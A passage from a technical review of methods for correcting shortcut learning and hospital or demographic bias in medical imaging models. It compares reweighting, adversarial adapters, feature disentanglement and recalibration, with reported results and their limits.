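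These results support the view that the head is at fault, because the encoder never changed. They don't show which method corrects it best. Nadir and colleagues report 58.6% for DFR on the same X-rays, but they used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so the encoder may explain the difference. The same caveat applies to the 57.3% for Just Train Twice, which trains one model, gives more weight to the images it got wrong, and trains again. This method doesn't require the developer to label the shortcut in the training data. Group distributionally robust optimisation does need those labels, because it repeatedly gives more weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

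Weighting can make a model worse overall. On ISIC 2020, a collection of skin photographs in which rulers are the shortcut, weighting raised the ordinary head's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6% but lowered its overall accuracy from 98.2% to 74.8%. The 98.2% is less impressive than it looks, because few of the lesions are malignant and a head that called them all benign would also score high. But the AUROC also fell, from 0.863 to 0.835, so the weighted head ranked patients slightly less well.

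### Removing the hospital from pathology features

Pathology encoders capture the source hospital so clearly that some researchers try to remove this information before training a diagnostic head. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, adds a small trainable adapter network to a frozen encoder. The adapter's output goes to two classifiers, one that predicts the disease and one that predicts the hospital. A *gradient reversal layer* before the hospital classifier passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the learning signal sent back to the adapter. As the hospital classifier learns to identify the hospital, the adapter therefore learns to remove the information that the classifier uses. Training requires the hospital and diagnosis for each image, which most archives already record, but a new patient needs no hospital label.

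The test used breast cancer slides from four hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas, 20 slides from each, all from White women aged 60 to 79. The disease task was to distinguish two types of breast cancer. With the encoder UNI, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58, while the AUROC for the disease fell from 0.98 to 0.96. Phikon-v2's hospital AUROC fell less, from 0.99 to 0.76. Across the 11 encoders, disease AUROC dropped by 0.01 or 0.02 in eight and stayed the same in three. Each drop is within the variation between runs, but none of the encoders improved, which suggests that the correction does slightly reduce disease AUROC.

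The experiment was poorly suited to detecting a larger loss of diagnostic information. Zhang kept only patches that another foundation model, CONCH, assigned to the right cancer type with more than 80% confidence. This removed mislabelled patches, but also difficult ones, where such a loss would matter most.

The hospital figures may also be too favourable. The paper doesn't make clear whether they come from a newly trained classifier or from the one the adapter had learned to defeat. For several encoders, hospital accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally common hospitals, which is more typical of a defeated classifier than a new one. A new classifier might still identify the hospital. The same four hospitals also supplied the training and test slides. A later paper, *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026),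 reports that the adapter maintains or improves disease classification, particularly on out-of-domain data.

Other groups have changed the features in different ways. Phuntsho and colleagues describe ScanGen, which trains a network on frozen features with a contrastive loss that accounts for the scanner. In predicting mutations of the gene *EGFR*, it raised the AUROC from 0.738 to 0.768 and cut a measure of variation between scanners from 0.389 to 0.121. The evaluation used only one group of patients, scanned on several machines. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, alter the encoder itself by training only a small set of added weights on strongly altered images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information afterwards.

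Methods like Zhang's adapter weaken one argument for recalibration, Kina and Petersen's claim that approaches based on invariant representations can't be used with frozen encoders. An adapter produces a new representation from the frozen encoder's output. It can suppress information in that output, but it can't add signs of disease that the encoder didn't record.

### Retraining the encoder

Müller and Berens (2026) give the fullest comparison of methods that train the encoder, in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. One task was to detect pleural effusion in CheXpert, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with an effusion or a woman without one. In the hardest test set, 95% showed either a man without an effusion or a woman with one. They ran a similar experiment on retinal scans,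 where the task was to detect drusen, small deposits linked to eye disease, and the shortcut was an artificial filter imitating scanner noise.

The simplest remedy, *rebalancing*, shows the network the rare combinations more often. *Adversarial training* uses gradient reversal, as Zhang's adapter does, but trains the whole encoder to hide the patient's sex. The remaining methods split the representation into two blocks, one for predicting disease and one for predicting sex, and penalise statistical dependence between them.

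They measured the dependence in three ways. *Distance correlation* measures whether images that lie far apart in one block also lie far apart in the other, and is zero only if the blocks are independent. *Mutual information* measures how much one block reveals about the other, and requires an additional neural network to estimate. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the distributions of the two blocks. Every method requires the shortcut's label for each training image, but not for new patients.

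The table shows AUROC on the reversed test sets, with standard deviations over five runs. The next column shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could predict sex from the part of the representation used for the disease (chance is 50%). The last column shows the training time on the X-rays.

| Method | Effusion | Drusen | Sex recovered | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 ± 0.04 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 85% | 6 |
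| Rebalancing | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.93 ± 0.05 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 ± 0.09 | 0.88 ± 0.05 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.97 ± 0.01 | 52% | 52 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.49 ± 0.04 | 0.82 ± 0.03 | 82% | 5 |

Müller and Berens conclude that the best models combine rebalancing with a split representation. The results on retinal scans support this, but on the X-rays rebalancing alone matched the best combination to within 0.01. After rebalancing, sex could still be partly recovered from the features, whereas the mutual information method had removed almost all trace of it. A model can apparently stop using a patient's sex even when its features still encode it.

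Adversarial training left more information behind than the fall in hospital AUROC with Zhang's adapter might suggest. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which wasn't used in the training, still identified sex in 69% of cases, so making one classifier fail during training evidently doesn't guarantee that another will fail.

Distance correlation probably does poorly on its own because its penalty conflicts with the task. When 95% of the training images pair effusion with men and its absence with women, a representation that identifies every effusion also identifies the patient's sex 95% of the time, so the penalty also penalises accurate detection of the disease. Rebalancing removes this conflict, and the method's score on the X-rays then rises from 0.49 to 0.85. This explanation can't be complete, because the mutual information penalty has the same conflict and succeeded without rebalancing.

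Maximum mean discrepancy may have failed for a different reason. The penalty, as Müller and Berens define it, is zero whenever the two blocks have the same distribution, even if the blocks are identical and each can be predicted exactly from the other. It therefore doesn't enforce the independence that the method is supposed to achieve.

These gains apply to very strong shortcuts. When the researchers varied the strength of the link, the methods made little difference on handwritten digits until 85% of the images followed the shortcut, and on retinal scans until about 90% did. On X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%. Müller and Berens defend their choice of 95% by citing the COVID-19 dataset that DeGrave and colleagues examined, in which each source supplied only one label. But rebalancing could not correct that dataset, because some combinations of label and source never occur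 in it.

They also trained small ResNet-18 networks from scratch, with a representation of only four numbers. A large pretrained encoder spreads information over hundreds of numbers, which may make it harder to separate disease from sex. Weighting is easy to apply at any size, but Puli and colleagues pointed out that it may have no effect on a network that can fit every training image.

### What removing information can cost

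Information about the hospital, the scanner or the patient can be relevant to the disease. Sikaroudi (2023), in *ALFA*, notes that features unique to one hospital may help with diagnosis. Removing such information risks what Phuntsho and colleagues call *over-alignment*. As with Guo and colleagues' distribution matching, making hospitals indistinguishable can erase signs of advanced disease if one of them treats sicker patients. It can also match images that were made in similar ways but show different conditions. A low hospital AUROC is therefore no evidence that a model has become more reliable, which only its performance at a hospital it has never seen can show.

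Recalibration avoids this problem because it deletes nothing, but it can discard real knowledge about a patient's risk. That is acceptable for chest drains, where the difference in prevalence arises from the treatment, but age is a harder case. Suppose a disease affects 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones, and a developer recalibrates the model as if the prevalence were 20% in both groups. If an older and a younger patient each have a correct probability of 50%, the model will give the older one 37% and the younger one 69%. If age is partly a cause of the disease, as Brown and colleagues warned, the corrected model is less accurate for both patients.

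Some such choice is unavoidable when prevalence differs between groups. Kina and Petersen draw on proofs by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Pleiss and colleagues that no model can then satisfy two fairness criteria at once, except in degenerate cases such as perfect prediction. The first criterion is that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies in every group, so that 30% of patients given a probability of 30% have the disease. The second is that patients with the same diagnosis get the same average score whatever their group. Recalibrating to a common prevalence removes the conflict, but the probabilities then no longer match each group's actual risk.

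### Whether corrections carry over to new hospitals

A correction that makes a model fairer or less dependent on a shortcut at one hospital may not work at another. Disease prevalence within each group can differ between hospitals, scanners can affect groups differently, and the new hospital may have shortcuts of its own. The experiments on chest drains, medical devices and patients' sex all drew their test images from the same collections as their training images. They show that the corrections work when the link between shortcut and disease changes but everything else stays the same.

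Kina and Petersen cite two broader studies, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization* (Yang and colleagues, 2024) and the benchmark MEDFAIR. In their summary, known remedies work only partly, often lower overall performance while only modestly reducing reliance on shortcuts, and vary greatly in effectiveness between datasets and types of shortcut. In the chest X-ray experiments by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, too, the few methods that narrowed the gap between men and women did much worse overall.

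The most encouraging evidence from unseen hospitals comes from Vardi and colleagues, who adjusted a small number of UNI's weights so that features from different hospitals had more similar distributions (described by Phuntsho and colleagues). On lung cancer slides from hospitals absent from training, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) rose from 81.6% to 83.8%. In a separate experiment that gave the method unlabelled slides from the target hospital, it rose from 78.8% to 84.9%. The larger gain makes sense because the method could use those slides to reduce the specific differences between the target hospital and the training hospitals.

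Unlabelled slides are much cheaper to collect than diagnoses, and a hospital may not need many. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) describes a classifier for stomach tissue that uses each hospital's average feature vector. Without retraining, estimating this average from 10 unlabelled slides at a new hospital changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 compared with using all of its slides. But information about the new hospital added very little in this case, since replacing its average with the mean of the four training hospitals' averages lowered the AUROC by only 0.0019, from 0.8374 to 0.8355.

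An average of this kind also reflects the hospital's patients, not just its equipment. If most of the first 10 slides show cancer, the average will contain signs of cancer, and subtracting it would remove some of them from every later slide. Collecting training data from more countries, as Vo and colleagues advise, avoids that problem, but the new images need diagnoses, and each new source may introduce a shortcut.
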